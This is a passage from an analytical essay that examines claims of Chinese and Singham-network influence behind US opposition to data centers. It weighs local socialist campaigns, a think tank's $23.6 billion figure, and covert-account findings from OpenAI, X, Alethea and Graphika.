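The list of signatories gives him some material, but not a lot. Masley went through 231 organizations and found two with loose ties to the Singham network:

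- **The Institute for Policy Studies** thanked Singham as an individual donor in its 2015 annual report. Its tax filing for fiscal year 2024 lists Jodie Evans, his wife, as a trustee.
- **Progressive Democrats of America** has Medea Benjamin, who co-founded CodePink with Evans, on its advisory board. Evans was on its own board in 2009.

Two out of 231 is less than 1 percent. "Loose" is perhaps too mild for the first case, because a trustee helps govern an organization. But neither connection shows that Singham or Evans had anything to do with the letter. Masley was looking for public ties, so he could have missed others.

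Adding the groups that received European money brings the total to about 14, or 6 percent. They include some of the best-known names on the letter, such as the Sierra Club, Greenpeace and Indivisible, which a senator's staff would probably notice more than a small local group. But Food & Water Watch is not among the 11 recipients that the Free Beacon names, and it could still have sent Congress a letter from more than 200 organizations without any of the signatories that Masley or the Free Beacon identified.

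### S. 4214 and its critics

The bill's export provision counts against the idea that China was behind the bill. According to Masley, S. 4214 would prohibit exports of advanced computing hardware to countries without equivalent AI safeguards, including China. The Chinese government has long objected to American restrictions on chips, as has Xue, one of the two Chinese scholars on Sanders's panel. If the Chinese government had any say over the text, it would surely have tried to keep this provision out.

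China might still welcome the bill, because a halt to American data center construction could be worth more to it than the chips it would lose, especially if it expects to make better ones itself. The provision is therefore good evidence that China didn't shape the bill, but weaker evidence about whether China wants it to pass.

Democratic Senator Mark Warner of Virginia called the bill "idiocy" and warned that it would give China the edge in AI. John Fetterman of Pennsylvania, also a Democratic senator, labeled it "China First" and argued that the US could have guardrails "without handing the win on AI to China."

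Lyman quotes Warner and Fetterman to show, fairly, that criticism of the campaign is bipartisan. But they object to what the bill would do, and neither alleges in the quoted remarks that foreigners were involved in it. A law can help a rival country without anyone there having asked for it, so they could be right about the effects of a moratorium even if Lyman is wrong about where the idea came from.

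Congress has not enacted S. 4214, which was still pending when Lyman published his report in May. The bill will expire if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

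## The socialist party's local campaigns

Lyman's first report followed foreign money and messages toward a bill in Congress. The second, *The Singham Ground Game*, came out on June 29, 2026, and describes how members of the Party for Socialism and Liberation (PSL), a small Marxist party, have been lobbying the city councils, county boards and zoning commissions that decide whether a particular data center gets built.

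The Bitcoin Policy Institute lists 21 PSL campaigns in 14 states and classes 14 of them as successful, five as active and two as failed. Its summary lists ten local moratoriums, one permanent ban and four projects that a council rejected or a developer dropped, which is 15 results, one more than the number of successful campaigns. The extra result is probably the one-year moratorium in New Orleans, where the institute still classes the campaign as active because the party now wants a permanent ban.

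This evidence is better than anything in the first report on two of the four questions. The campaigns were certainly about data centers, and the party's members did things that can change a local vote, such as knocking on doors, collecting signatures and filling hearings. It is much less clear who funds the party, or how many of these projects would have gone ahead without its campaigns.

The headline of BPI's press release, *China-Aligned 'Ground Game' Stalled or Blocked $23.6 Billion in American AI Infrastructure* (2026), attributes the whole effect to the PSL. The dataset behind the report uses a looser definition, which includes investment that was "delayed, scaled back, or blocked" in campaigns where the PSL was "a critical mobilizer". A project can stall during a campaign for other reasons, and whether the PSL's role was "critical" is a judgment that has to be checked case by case.

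### The party and its link to Singham

Former members of the Workers World Party, an older communist group, founded the PSL in 2004. The PSL wants a revolutionary socialist government. Catenacci (2026), in *China-Tied Socialist Group Behind ‘Citizens’ Who Blocked $1.6B ‘Racist’ Data Center*, quotes its view that "for the planet to live, capitalism must end." This belief gives the party its own reasons to oppose a data center for Amazon or Google.

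The PSL's presidential ticket won 167,772 votes in 2024, about twice its 2020 total but only around 0.1 percent of the votes cast. The party has a stronger local presence. The Bitcoin Policy Institute counts at least 28 "Liberation Centers", or storefront organizing offices, and Arizona State University's *Socialism in Arizona* (2026) puts the number of chapters at over a hundred. National vote totals are a poor guide to the party's influence at a council meeting, where a few dozen regular attendees may be the largest organized group.

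The party is linked to Singham through people who have held roles at nonprofits he funds. Claudia De la Cruz, its 2024 presidential candidate, had helped lead one of them, The People's Forum. Free Beacon's *Notorious, China-Based American Mogul Is Running Shadowy Influence Campaign* points to Brian Becker, a PSL leader who also has a role at another, BreakThrough News.

This overlap could help the party even if Singham never gave it money. A charity can employ people who lead a party in their own time, and a friendly news outlet can give that party publicity. It is hard to tell how much the PSL gains this way, and harder to tell whether any of the benefit reaches a chapter in Wisconsin or North Carolina.

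Direct funding from Singham would be a much stronger link, but BPI's investigation didn't find a payment from him to the party, as Masley noted. Some people still write as if the funding were established. Arizona State University, for example, describes the PSL as "funded with millions of dollars" by Singham. The House Oversight Committee's *Letter to Neville Singham* (2025), dated June 13, gave him two weeks to hand over all records of funding to the PSL from him or at his direction. Lawmakers evidently suspected that such funding existed, but their request doesn't prove it.

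The PSL doesn't disclose where its money comes from, according to the Free Beacon, so the lack of a known payment from Singham doesn't rule out that he funded it. A donor could have given the party a large sum without it appearing in the kind of tax filing that revealed Singham's grants to nonprofits. It is reasonable to conclude that the party and the Singham network share leaders and opinions, but whether the network has funded the party is unknown.

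The title *The Singham Ground Game* therefore implies more than BPI can support. A later report, commissioned by the free-market group Consumer Action for a Strong Economy, has the same weakness. It repeats the first report's argument about convergence and applies it to a smaller set of groups. According to The Daily Wire, it argues that money, media and organizing capacity "converge in the same ecosystem" and places the PSL among the organizations at the center.

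### How BPI reached $23.6 billion

BPI added up the announced values of five projects:

| Project | Value | Share of total | What happened | The PSL's part, in BPI's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeForest, Wisconsin | $12.0 billion | 51% | The developer, QTS, withdrew in January 2026 | Backed a residents' group |
| Prince George's County, Maryland | $5.0 billion | 21% | The county paused permits, then adopted a two-year moratorium | Led the campaign |
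| Tucson, Arizona | $3.6 billion | 15% | The city refused to annex the land, and the project moved | Worked with two other groups |
| Chandler, Arizona | $2.0 billion | 8% | The city council rejected the rezoning, 7–0 | Two chapters turned out residents |
| Franklin Township, Indianapolis | $1.0 billion | 4% | Google withdrew in September 2025 | Amplified a residents' campaign |

The Bitcoin Policy Institute (BPI) calls the total conservative, and it is in one respect, because at least five other stalled projects had no public price and count as zero. BPI also leaves out a much larger project in Utah that is going ahead at a smaller size, and a $1.6 billion project in Cleveland, where the city has denied a permit but the party is still campaigning. Five months after the report, Catenacci valued a blocked project in DeKalb County, Georgia, at $1.6 billion. If that is the DeKalb project BPI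 lists without a price, adding it would bring the total to $25.2 billion.

The total is generous in another respect. BPI credits the party with the full value of a project whether it ran the campaign or joined someone else's, and whether the project died or only moved. These choices matter a lot:

| Counting rule | Projects left | Total | Share of $23.6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out Tucson, because the project moved | Four | $20.0 billion | 85% |
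| Count only projects that a council rejected or a developer dropped, without moving | DeForest, Chandler, Franklin Township | $15.0 billion | 64% |
| Leave out the two where residents led or the party only gave support | Prince George's County, Tucson, Chandler | $10.6 billion | 45% |
| Count only those where the PSL led or BPI mentions no other group | Prince George's County, Chandler | $7.0 billion | 30% |
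| Count only the one that BPI describes as led by the PSL | Prince George's County | $5.0 billion | 21% |

The figure shrinks further if it includes only projects that are definitely over and in which the party played a leading role. That excludes the Prince George's County project, which is on hold, and leaves only Chandler, at $2 billion, though even there BPI doesn't say outright that the party led.

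None of these rules is the single correct one. A delay of several months costs a developer money, so giving Tucson some weight is reasonable, and a group that plays a supporting role in a campaign may still change the outcome. But the $23.6 billion figure is at the top of the range, and more than half of it comes from a village where residents had their own organization.

BPI's figure is also a fairly small part of the national total, about 8 percent of the $286 billion in projects that Data Center Watch counted as blocked or delayed in 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. The decisive events in all five cases fell within that period, between August 2025 and January 2026. Prince George's County alone accounts for less than 2 percent of the total.

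### Prince George's County

The Maryland project, a $5 billion data center campus called Brightseat Tech Park, would occupy nearly 90 acres in Landover that have been mostly vacant since a shopping mall closed there in 2002. County planners approved it in 2024. NPR's *An unexpected activist emerged to help block a $5 billion data center* (2026) follows Taylor Frazier McCollum, who was living in her grandfather's house less than a mile from the site and opposed the plan as soon as she heard about it.

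McCollum had never been an activist. In June 2025 she started a petition warning of light, heat and air pollution and of falling property values, according to Megan Sayles of the newspaper AFRO. The following winter she spoke about air quality and electric bills on a panel at the University of Maryland. She said in The Black Explosion's *‘I’m doing it for our collective future’* (2026) that officials and developers "are not concerned about us as individuals". Pollsters hear the same complaints from data center opponents all over the country.

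The PSL worked with her openly. Its Washington chapter helped organize the university panel, and Streetcar Suburbs News covered a press conference that the party and local advocates held before a public meeting, with five speakers and a crowd of about 50. The Bitcoin Policy Institute (BPI) adds that the chapter coached residents in canvassing and that its rallies drew hundreds. BPI's best evidence is a WAMU headline, published by the end of 2025, that described the party as "leading the fight" in the county. WAMU is a local public radio station with no stake in the argument about China.

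On September 15, 2025, County Executive Aisha Braveboy paused data center projects by executive order. She also called a 2021 law that had sped up approvals "a huge mistake". In July 2026 the county approved a two-year moratorium.

However, BPI misattributes the petition when it says "the PSL petition" had more than 20,000 signatures "before the county paused data-center permitting". Local accounts agree that McCollum started it. The numbers also look wrong for that date. In *Next steps in the fight!*, McCollum (2025) told supporters on September 7 that the petition had 12,705 signatures and that the goal was 15,000 by the following Wednesday. Her December 15 update, *Urgent ask of Prince George’s Residents* (2025), put the count at a little over 21,000. To reach 20,000 before the pause, the petition would have needed about 7,300 more signatures in eight days, then only about 1,000 in the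 next three months. That is possible, since an executive order might well make people lose interest, but it is more likely that the petition passed 20,000 after the pause.

The correction changes the story somewhat, because it means that a resident started the petition and the party only helped spread it. It also means that the county executive acted after about 13,000 to 15,000 signatures, which is still a lot for a dispute over one old mall.

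The campaign very probably changed the outcome. The county had strong reasons to want the project. A Six Flags park had closed, the Washington Commanders were planning to leave, thousands of federal workers had lost their jobs and the budget was in deficit. Wanika Fisher, a council member who supports some data center projects, told McCollum at a meeting in September 2026, "I don't see where the money is coming from." The pause also came before most of the national swing in public opinion, so Braveboy wasn't simply following the polls.

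It is harder to say how much of this was the party's doing. Staci Hartwell, a longtime environmental activist in the county, told NPR that she had struggled for years to get people interested in data centers before McCollum came along. Her account suggests that the campaign had needed a neighbor people could identify with, while the WAMU headline suggests that it had needed experienced organizers. Both arrived within a few months of each other, and the coalition also included the local Indivisible group and several environmental organizations, so this one case can't show how much each contributed.

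This is only a guess, but the party probably contributed substantially, because canvassing is a skill that few people starting their first petition have. Nature Forward, an environmental group that also followed the project, however, credits McCollum's petition and the local movement that grew out of it, and its explanation of why the movement caught on doesn't rely on the party.

### How the Maryland story grew in the retelling

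NPR's profile of McCollum, published on November 7, 2026, placed her in a mixed coalition, where socialists and environmentalists worked with residents who were upset about what they paid for electricity or had never organized before. Within four days, conservative outlets had reframed the story as one about China.

The first was the Washington Free Beacon. Its November 10 article, *‘Grassroots’ Single Mom Activist Behind Maryland Data Center Moratorium* (Catenacci, 2026), reported that McCollum had "extensive support" from the PSL, which had promoted her campaign widely and provided signs with its logo for demonstrations. Catenacci called the party China-linked because of its ties to Singham. That month World Tribune, another conservative site, repeated an account of the petition's growth that probably comes from this article.

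Townhall took up the story the next day in *A 'Grassroots' Effort That Blocked a $5 Billion Data Center in Maryland* (Bolt, 2026). The rest of the headline alleges ties to the Chinese Communist Party, and the article's web address describes the Maryland activist as "reportedly bankrolled" by it. That goes well beyond Catenacci's summary, in which the socialist party gave the campaign publicity and signs, and a man in China had ties to the socialist party.

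For the allegation to apply to McCollum, Beijing would have to be funding or directing Singham, Singham would have to be funding the PSL, and the PSL would have to be paying McCollum. Nobody has shown the first two, and providing signs and publicity is not the same as paying her. McCollum's known finances also fit badly with the idea of a wealthy sponsor. She told NPR that she wants to pay off her debts and find a home before she thinks about running for office. She has missed work to attend meetings and depends on her family for rides and childcare.

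Outside grants that Hartwell and others found have allowed her to visit communities fighting data centers in Atlanta, Memphis and Zambia. These trips resulted from her success in Landover, so they can't explain it, though it would be fair to ask who made the grants, as it would be for any campaigner.

The party's involvement was already public when Catenacci presented it as a "revelation". WAMU had put it in a headline in 2025, a student newspaper had reported the joint panel in March, and BPI had published its own account in June. The PSL also acted under its own name in Landover, where its logo was on the signs.

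### DeForest, Tucson and the other large projects

DeForest is a village north of Madison, Wisconsin. QTS, a data center company backed by the investment firm Blackstone, wanted to build a $12 billion campus on 1,600 acres there. The plan depended on the village annexing the land from the neighboring town of Vienna, so village officials could effectively veto it. On January 27, 2026, they declared the project "not feasible", and QTS withdrew.

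According to the Bitcoin Policy Institute, PSL Madison organized "alongside" a residents' group called No Data Center in DeForest, after months of local opposition. BPI also mentions an investigation by Wisconsin Watch, a nonprofit newsroom, into nondisclosure agreements connected with the deal. So even on BPI's account, QTS faced opposition from residents as well as the party, and a news story suggesting that officials had been keeping secrets. That story could plausibly have turned the village against a project of this size without the party's help.

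BPI calls DeForest "one of the PSL's biggest Midwest fights", and it was one of the biggest by dollar value. But a project's dollar value doesn't measure how much the party did to stop it. DeForest makes up half of BPI's total because PSL Madison took part in the opposition, whether or not the party affected the village's decision.

In Tucson, PSL opposed Project Blue, a $3.6 billion campus linked to Amazon. It worked with the No Desert Data Center Coalition and the local branch of the Democratic Socialists of America, a much larger socialist organization. BPI quotes the news site CaloNews on how quickly the groups filled city halls with worried residents. The city council voted 7–0 against annexing the site in August 2025, and Amazon pulled out in December.

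The project survived by moving to unincorporated Pima County, outside the city's control. Local victories are often limited in this way. An annexation vote decides whether a city will take in land and serve it, so a developer who can get water, power and permits elsewhere may not need the city's approval. Opponents delayed the project by several months and drove away its best-known customer, but moving the project would have done very little for a foreign government hoping to reduce the amount of computing in the United States.

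The campaign in Chandler, near Phoenix, supports BPI's case better. Two PSL chapters mobilized residents against a $2 billion rezoning, which the council unanimously rejected in December 2025. Lexsiri Coronado of PSL Phoenix complained that ordinary people, rather than the companies, had to pay for the extra energy. Ramaswamy's voters in Ohio or residents of upstate New York might make a similar argument.

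In Franklin Township, on the edge of Indianapolis, BPI itself credits a local residents' group with leading the opposition and describes the PSL as "a documented participant that touted the win". Google withdrew its petition minutes before a City-County Council vote, when at least 17 members had already pledged to vote no. A claim that the PSL was critical there would need evidence that it had persuaded some of those 17.

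### Charlotte and the temporary pauses

Most of the campaigns that BPI counts as successful ended in moratoriums, many of them short. Charlotte, North Carolina, is typical. American Tower Corporation was planning two data centers in a residential part of East Charlotte. The local PSL chapter knocked on doors, circulated a petition and led a demonstration of about 50 people. On June 8, 2026, after opponents packed a hearing, the city council voted 11–0 for a 150-day moratorium.

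The party credits residents with the result. "It really was the people that put enough pressure" on the council, said Dana Alhasan of PSL Charlotte, in a quotation that the Bitcoin Policy Institute includes. An organizer has reason to say this, since the PSL's politics depend on the idea that ordinary people can beat corporations. But the council voted 11–0. A determined group might have swung the vote if only one or two members had been in doubt. Broader public pressure is a more natural explanation for a unanimous vote that included members who have nothing to fear from socialists.

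Other members have described similarly mundane aims. In Fayetteville, where 60 to 70 people rallied in the rain, Isaac Lapac said the party wanted a moratorium to allow for "the necessary discussion and research". The city agreed to a 120-day pause, and surrounding Cumberland County agreed to six months. In Prichard, Alabama, PSL member Michael Tobias wanted to be sure that the jobs would go to people from Prichard, which suggests that preventing construction was not his only purpose. But the party goes further in many places, and often asks for a permanent ban as soon as it has won a pause.

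BPI counts a 150-day pause in Charlotte, a one-year pause in Denver and a permanent ban in Monterey Park, California, equally as successes. A pause of a few months gives a council time to write zoning rules, after which the developer may well build. About 86 percent of Monterey Park voters approved the ban in June 2026, and PSL Los Angeles was one of six partners in the coalition behind it. The party gets a tenth of one percent of the vote in presidential elections, so it can't have supplied more than a small fraction of that majority, though it could have helped collect the roughly 4,500 petition signatures.

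The party also has an interest in exaggerating its role. In Cleveland, the mayor's office denied a developer's permit because the project had failed a zoning review, and the local chapter posted "WE WON" on Instagram the same day. BPI notes that local coverage didn't credit any single group. BPI cites a PSL chapter, itself or both for its accounts of ten of the 21 campaigns, including Cleveland, and news outlets for the other eleven. Both the party and BPI want people to believe that socialists are beating Big Tech, so neither has much reason to ask whether it is true.

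### Fights the party stayed out of

BPI built its list by looking for places where the PSL had campaigned. This is a sensible way to find out what the party has been doing, but it can't show how much difference the party makes, because every case on the list involves the party.

Opponents have won many similar fights that aren't on BPI's list, including one in College Station, Texas, where the party wasn't involved. In September 2025, hundreds of people crowded into the city hall there to oppose a 600-megawatt project. Data Center Frontier's *Community Watch* describes nearly six hours of testimony from more than 75 speakers and a petition with over 5,000 signatures. The council voted unanimously against the land sale that the project needed.

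Calvert County, Maryland, is near Landover but has very different politics. Amazon had planned seven facilities there near a nuclear plant. In the Republican primary in June 2026, opponents of data centers defeated three incumbents, including the president and vice president of the county commission, and Amazon later withdrew its plan. "It just shows the power of the people," one of the winning candidates told The Banner, sounding much like Dana Alhasan.

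Two examples prove only that the party isn't necessary, but the national counts suggest that such cases are more typical than exceptional. Data Center Watch recorded 48 blocked or delayed projects in 2025 and 75 in the first quarter of 2026. Even if these include all 21 of BPI's campaigns and count some projects twice, around a hundred remain in which BPI attributes no role to the PSL.

The party won 14 of the 16 campaigns that have finished, or 87.5 percent, and BPI writes that it "wins far more often than not". Lyman could answer that this record is unusually good, but that depends on how often opponents elsewhere win, and BPI doesn't give a rate for them.

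The headline figure means little without that missing number, as some arithmetic shows. Call the success rate with the party *p* and the success rate in comparable fights without it *q*. If the party causes the difference, its share of the credit for the successes is (*p* − *q*)/*p*. Here *p* is 0.875. If opponents in comparable places win half the time without the party, its share is 0.375/0.875, or 43 percent, which is about $10.1 billion of the $23.6 billion. If they win three quarters of the time, the share falls to one seventh, or about $3.4 billion. If they win 87.5 percent of the time, it is zero. These values of *q* are invented, and the calculation assumes that the party makes the same difference to large and small projects.

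The 87.5 percent figure is doubtful because party chapters are more likely to post about a victory than about a hearing where they spoke and lost. A list that draws on their posts will probably miss some defeats.

The two failures that BPI found, in Sangamon County, Illinois, and Louisville, Kentucky, were both in campaigns for which it mentions no group other than the party. BPI mentions other groups, though not always by name, in its accounts of twelve of the 16 finished campaigns, and the party won all twelve. Of the remaining four, the party won in Prince George's County and Chandler and lost in Sangamon County and Louisville. If the two losses had fallen at random among the 16, the chance of both landing in that group of four would be (4 × 3)/(16 × 15), or 5 percent.

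This pattern is weak evidence because the numbers are very small, one notices it only after looking for it, and Prince George's County had a broad coalition even though BPI doesn't list its members. Still, one would expect it if the party did well mainly where many other people already opposed data centers.

A proper test would start from a list of all the projects that faced organized opposition over some period, whoever was involved. For each one, a researcher would record whether and when the PSL took part, and the project's final outcome. The researcher would then have to compare similar fights, because the party's chapters are mostly in or near cities, many of them heavily Democratic, and opposition to data centers is stronger among Democrats. A village that has to annex land for a project can also block it more easily than a county where the zoning already allows it. Without adjusting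 for such differences, the researcher would credit the party with the effects of local conditions.

The other difficulty is that the party will look more effective than it is if its chapters tend to join campaigns that are already going well, and less effective if they choose the hardest fights. Researchers could avoid this by comparing places that had a PSL chapter before the data center boom with similar places that didn't, whether or not the chapter joined the local fight. Nobody founded those chapters to stop data centers, so their locations can't be a response to how a particular fight was going.

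Such a study would be tedious but not especially difficult. BPI has published its half of the data for anyone to download, and trackers such as Data Center Watch and Heatmap have been collecting much of the rest.

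## Covert accounts found by OpenAI, X and Alethea

Lyman's first report describes no fake accounts, forged articles or other covert propaganda. OpenAI, X and Alethea released evidence of that kind over the next three months or so. It supports the allegation by showing that people in China probably did pose as Americans to complain about data centers. But they posted very little about the subject, and almost nobody seems to have noticed.

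### ChatGPT users in China

OpenAI can read what people type into ChatGPT, so it can sometimes detect an influence campaign while someone is still drafting the posts. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, published on June 10, 2026, describes two groups of accounts that the company had banned, which it named "Data Center Bandwagon" and "Tech and Tariffs". Only the first wrote about data centers.

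The Data Center Bandwagon operators wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese. They used VPNs, which disguise a user's location, because OpenAI doesn't allow access from China. They asked for short comments in the voices of Americans from various backgrounds, and for comic strips about a grid operator's capacity auction, with facts taken from a real regional newspaper. They argued that data centers raise peak demand, which increases the auction price that households then pay. Accounts on X posted the results next to links to genuine news stories.

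The work was not very skillful. Few angry ratepayers would think to search for one of the hashtags, #capacityauction, and another, #datacentersuccess, sounds like advertising for the industry.

The same operators also tried to get ChatGPT to write insults about Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known online as Teacher Li. They posed as Chinese immigrants to encourage a former Chinese police officer, now in the United States, to criticize the country on YouTube. OpenAI concluded that they probably worked on a social media team at a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients.

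OpenAI doesn't say that any of those clients asked for posts about data centers. The operators also used ChatGPT to polish their work reports, so they presumably had to account for their time to someone. A contractor in that position may care more about having posts to show than about whether any American reads them, though this is a guess.

One of their reports, about Facebook, recommended building believable everyday personas, buying advertisements and keeping backup accounts in case Facebook removed the first ones. OpenAI doesn't describe the results of any attempt to carry out this plan for data centers, and the data center posts it shows are all from X.

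Tech and Tariffs attacked American trade policy and what it called a US drive for technological dominance. Its operators wanted cartoons of President Trump and specified that Xi Jinping must not appear. One operator called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform with comments. OpenAI thought the operators' vocabulary was consistent with that of people connected to China's public security system, but couldn't identify a specific institution. The finding about a private company and provincial clients applies only to Data Center Bandwagon.

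OpenAI found "no evidence of meaningful breakout" from the campaigns. Breakout means that a post spreads beyond the fake accounts to real people, for example through another platform, a news story or a celebrity. OpenAI put Tech and Tariffs in Category One, the lowest of six levels on the Breakout Scale, which OpenAI's Nimmo devised.

According to Masley, Linvill, the Clemson researcher, argued that a Chinese government serious about covertly shaping the debate probably wouldn't have used OpenAI's own product. OpenAI also remarked on the irony, and noted that China's strategy for such operations favors Chinese models that operators run themselves. Both observations suggest that Data Center Bandwagon was a low priority and that OpenAI wouldn't see a more careful operation.

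### The 200 accounts on X

On August 27, 2026, X said it had identified about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts involved in influence operations. Around 200 of them had posted about AI and energy policy in a way that X thought could manipulate the American debate. They wrote about electricity prices, strain on the grid and data center companies getting rich at the public's expense. X didn't name the accounts or say who ran them.

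Linvill found some of the posts on a Clemson platform that keeps data from suspended X accounts. He searched for #capacityauction, which was visible in X's screenshots. *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) reports that he found 90 posts, all from January. Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it, and at least 59 accounts had received no engagement. "No real humans saw these posts about data centers," Linvill told Business Insider.

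He can't quite know that, because the 59 accounts are less than a third of X's 200, a search for one hashtag misses posts without it, and people can read a post without liking it. But if all 200 accounts posted two or three times each, the total was still only 400 to 600 posts.

X's announcement and the report OpenAI had published eleven weeks earlier probably describe the same Chinese campaign against data centers. The hashtag matches, and TechSpot's *X says China used hundreds of bot accounts to amplify fears* (2026) notes that at least two of the images X published had already appeared in OpenAI's report. The campaign had been over for months by the time X announced it.

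The posts contained a good deal of truth. Several linked to local coverage of PJM's auction, where the price had reached its cap of $333.44 per megawatt-day. One article the accounts shared came from the Southern Maryland Chronicle, a local news site. Its owner, David Higgins II, told the Free Beacon for *Chinese Fake Accounts Push Anti-Data Center Drive* that he had no relationship with the accounts and did not know who operated them. The accounts misled readers about who was posting, but a bot farm sharing the Chronicle's story did not make it less accurate.

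Some people soon made the finding sound larger. Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman who founded a nonprofit promoting AI safeguards, told Deseret News (2026), "It's not just 200; it's probably 200,000." X had said nothing to support that. TechRadar wrote in the headline of *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* that the accounts posted "to thousands of followers", which is hard to reconcile with what Linvill found. X's announcement had 3.2 million views by September 1, which means far more people learned about the posts from X than could have seen them in January.

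OpenAI and X's owner, Elon Musk, both depend on data centers for their AI businesses, and both would benefit if the public associated opposition to data centers with China. This is a reason to be careful with their attributions, which rest partly on data that outsiders can't see. It is less of a reason to doubt OpenAI's account of the campaign's reach, because a company trying to exaggerate the threat probably wouldn't have reported that the campaign failed. X published no figures on reach, and Linvill's figures came from elsewhere.

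Renée DiResta, who spent years analyzing networks of covert accounts at the Stanford Internet Observatory, writes in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (2026) that Twitter, as X was then called, often released data on the accounts it had removed. Outside researchers then examined what the accounts had done and whether anyone had paid attention. DiResta writes that Twitter's technical data, such as IP addresses and login patterns, might show that a network was operating from China, but didn't always show who ran it or whether the government directed it. The same limits apply to X's announcement, and outsiders now have less data to examine.

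### Alethea's three layers

Alethea, which tracks influence campaigns, looked at a wider range of material than OpenAI or X. It monitored state media, websites and social networks from January to June 2026 and published its findings on July 9. Alethea's *All Politics Are Local, Until There's a Foreign Megaphone* (2026) describes three layers: open state media, covert operations, and "AI slop", or mass-produced AI-generated content.

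| Who | What they published | About American data centers? | Who is thought to run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media | About 700 mentions in six months | Yes, at least in part | The three governments |
| Storm-1516 | Fake articles about a data center in Armenia | No | Russian state actors |
| Rybar, a Telegram channel | A post called "America against data centers" | Yes | Pro-Kremlin operators linked to a Russian state-owned conglomerate |
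| Portal Kombat, a network of hundreds of websites | Claims that data centers steal rural water and electricity | Yes | A Russian-linked network |
| Facebook pages such as "Life in Oklahoma" | AI-generated images | Yes | Anonymous administrators in Bangladesh |
| A cluster of TikTok accounts | Near-identical "breaking news" videos with AI narration | Yes | Unknown |

The state media count is useful because Lyman didn't say how often these outlets covered the subject. Seven hundred mentions in six months is about four a day across three countries. Masley, citing the New York Times' story on the research, notes that this was a small fraction of each country's AI coverage. The mentions also weren't necessarily attacks. Alethea counted roughly 46 Chinese articles that presented China's computing as a success and America's as a failure, and one of its examples is a broadcast about the growth of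 China's own "smart economy".

Alethea found that a Chinese state outlet had published satellite imagery of a data center in Gainesville, Virginia, and had written in English that AI development threatened Americans' physical and financial well-being. This is closer to the alarming environmental message Lyman attributed to Chinese media than anything he quoted. But the outlet published it openly, like the CGTN and China Daily items, rather than through fake accounts.

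The most elaborate forgeries Alethea found were Storm-1516's fake articles about Firebird, a data center with Nvidia chips that is under construction in Hrazdan, Armenia. One article, on a website imitating TechCrunch, predicted a magnitude-7.4 earthquake there within 35 days, and an Iranian Revolutionary Guard spokesperson helped to spread it. A week later, a second article, published under a real technology journalist's name on an imitation of Gizmodo, claimed that the site's power supply and cooling couldn't support the project.

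Armenia is the more likely reason for those stories. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) examines 45 Storm-1516 campaigns against the country, some of them about assassinations and marriage scandals. Armenia has been moving closer to the West, and the data center is a joint project with the United States. A Russian operation that was already attacking Armenia's leaders would have wanted to attack the project even if no Americans had opposed data centers at home. In its opening summary, Alethea nevertheless says that it found coordinated campaigns amplifying opposition "across the United States", and lists Storm-1516 among the covert operations.

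Rybar is better evidence that Russia took an interest in the American debate. Its post described humming warehouses, floodlights and rising bills. In 2024 the State Department assessed that Rybar had targeted an earlier American dispute, creating an account called "TEXASvsUSA" to exploit the standoff between Texas and the federal government over the border. But Rybar published the data center post under its own name, so "covert" describes its links to the conglomerate better than the post itself. Rybar also dismissed OpenAI's findings and called the American opposition "organic", which Alethea reads as an attempt to discredit any future accusation. Alethea may be right, although many Americans who had never heard of Rybar were saying the same thing.

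Neither of Alethea's write-ups gives an audience figure for this material or identifies a project that it helped delay. Alethea warns of stalled permits and says that while one AI-narrated video is unlikely to change opinions, a hundred of them served to the same zip code "can". It offers no evidence for that. Alethea sells monitoring and communications advice to companies facing this kind of opposition, and invites them to get in touch.

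The New York Times led its July 10 print edition with a story based largely on the research. ScheerPost's *Will reports of foreign influence campaigns be used to discredit valid criticisms* (2026) raised the concern that such coverage would make it easier to dismiss real opponents as foreign dupes. Alethea doesn't deserve all the blame for any such effect, since it wrote that foreign states "did not create this grievance."

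### Pages run for money

The Bangladeshi Facebook pages don't fit well in a list of state operations, because they could exist without a government's involvement. They have local-sounding names, and their administrators share AI-generated pictures against data centers and repost them on Threads and Instagram. Dina Sadek, an analyst at the social media analytics company Graphika, says in WIRED's *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers* that such pages may exist only "for monetization purposes". Facebook pays some page owners according to how well their posts perform, AI-generated pictures cost almost nothing to make, and data centers make people angry.

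This explanation also accounts for much of what the industry has noticed. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) reports that pro-AI groups blame China, its proxies and other countries in its sphere of influence for a barrage of apparently automated messages. Masley agrees that many popular posts against data centers seem to come from foreign bots, but he sees no pattern in the countries they come from and thinks the bots' owners probably want attention and money. A state campaign would presumably show more of a pattern.

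A page run for profit can still affect people. It may well reach more Americans than the accounts on X did, because its owner has a financial reason to find out what works. If these pages did harden anyone's views, the influence was foreign in that a person in Bangladesh published the posts, but no state would have directed it.

### Researchers who started from the conversation

OpenAI and X started with suspicious accounts and then looked at what those accounts had posted. Graphika instead looked for signs of foreign organization in the wider opposition to data centers, which it had followed for a year on Facebook, Bluesky, TikTok and other platforms. That approach is better for judging how important foreign influence is, because it includes the popular posts regardless of who wrote them.

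In June, Sadek said Graphika had "not yet seen evidence of organized or scaled influence operations" that it could trace to a foreign actor, with two exceptions. One was the pages with administrators in Bangladesh. The other was a network of accounts with AI-generated faces that commented on many social issues across several platforms and mentioned American technology companies only "sporadically". She added that "domestic US actors are leading the online anti-data center conversation."

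Linvill had reached a similar view by then. "We haven't found much," he told NPR, adding that the social media bots China controls weren't posting much about data centers. He and Sadek both made their comments around the time of OpenAI's report, before X's announcement, but Linvill's own check of X's accounts in August gave him no reason to change his mind.

Later findings have added little about data centers. A radio station's website published *China-Linked Bot Farm Spread Anti-Data Center Content, X And OpenAI Find* (2026) on August 28. It reports that Graphika linked 119 accounts on ten platforms to Spamouflage, a large Chinese state-linked network of fake accounts, and that the 119 accounts posted about AI and data centers. The article is weak evidence because it gives no title or date for Graphika's analysis and no figures for reach. The accounts may also be the network that Sadek had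 already mentioned.

On October 30, four days before the midterm elections, Graphika's *The #Americans* described three sets of Spamouflage-linked accounts posing as American voters. Chinese operators were evidently still willing to impersonate Americans that autumn. Graphika's summary says the accounts spread divisive political narratives but doesn't mention data centers, as it probably would have if they had been a major theme.

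### The campaign against rare earth plants

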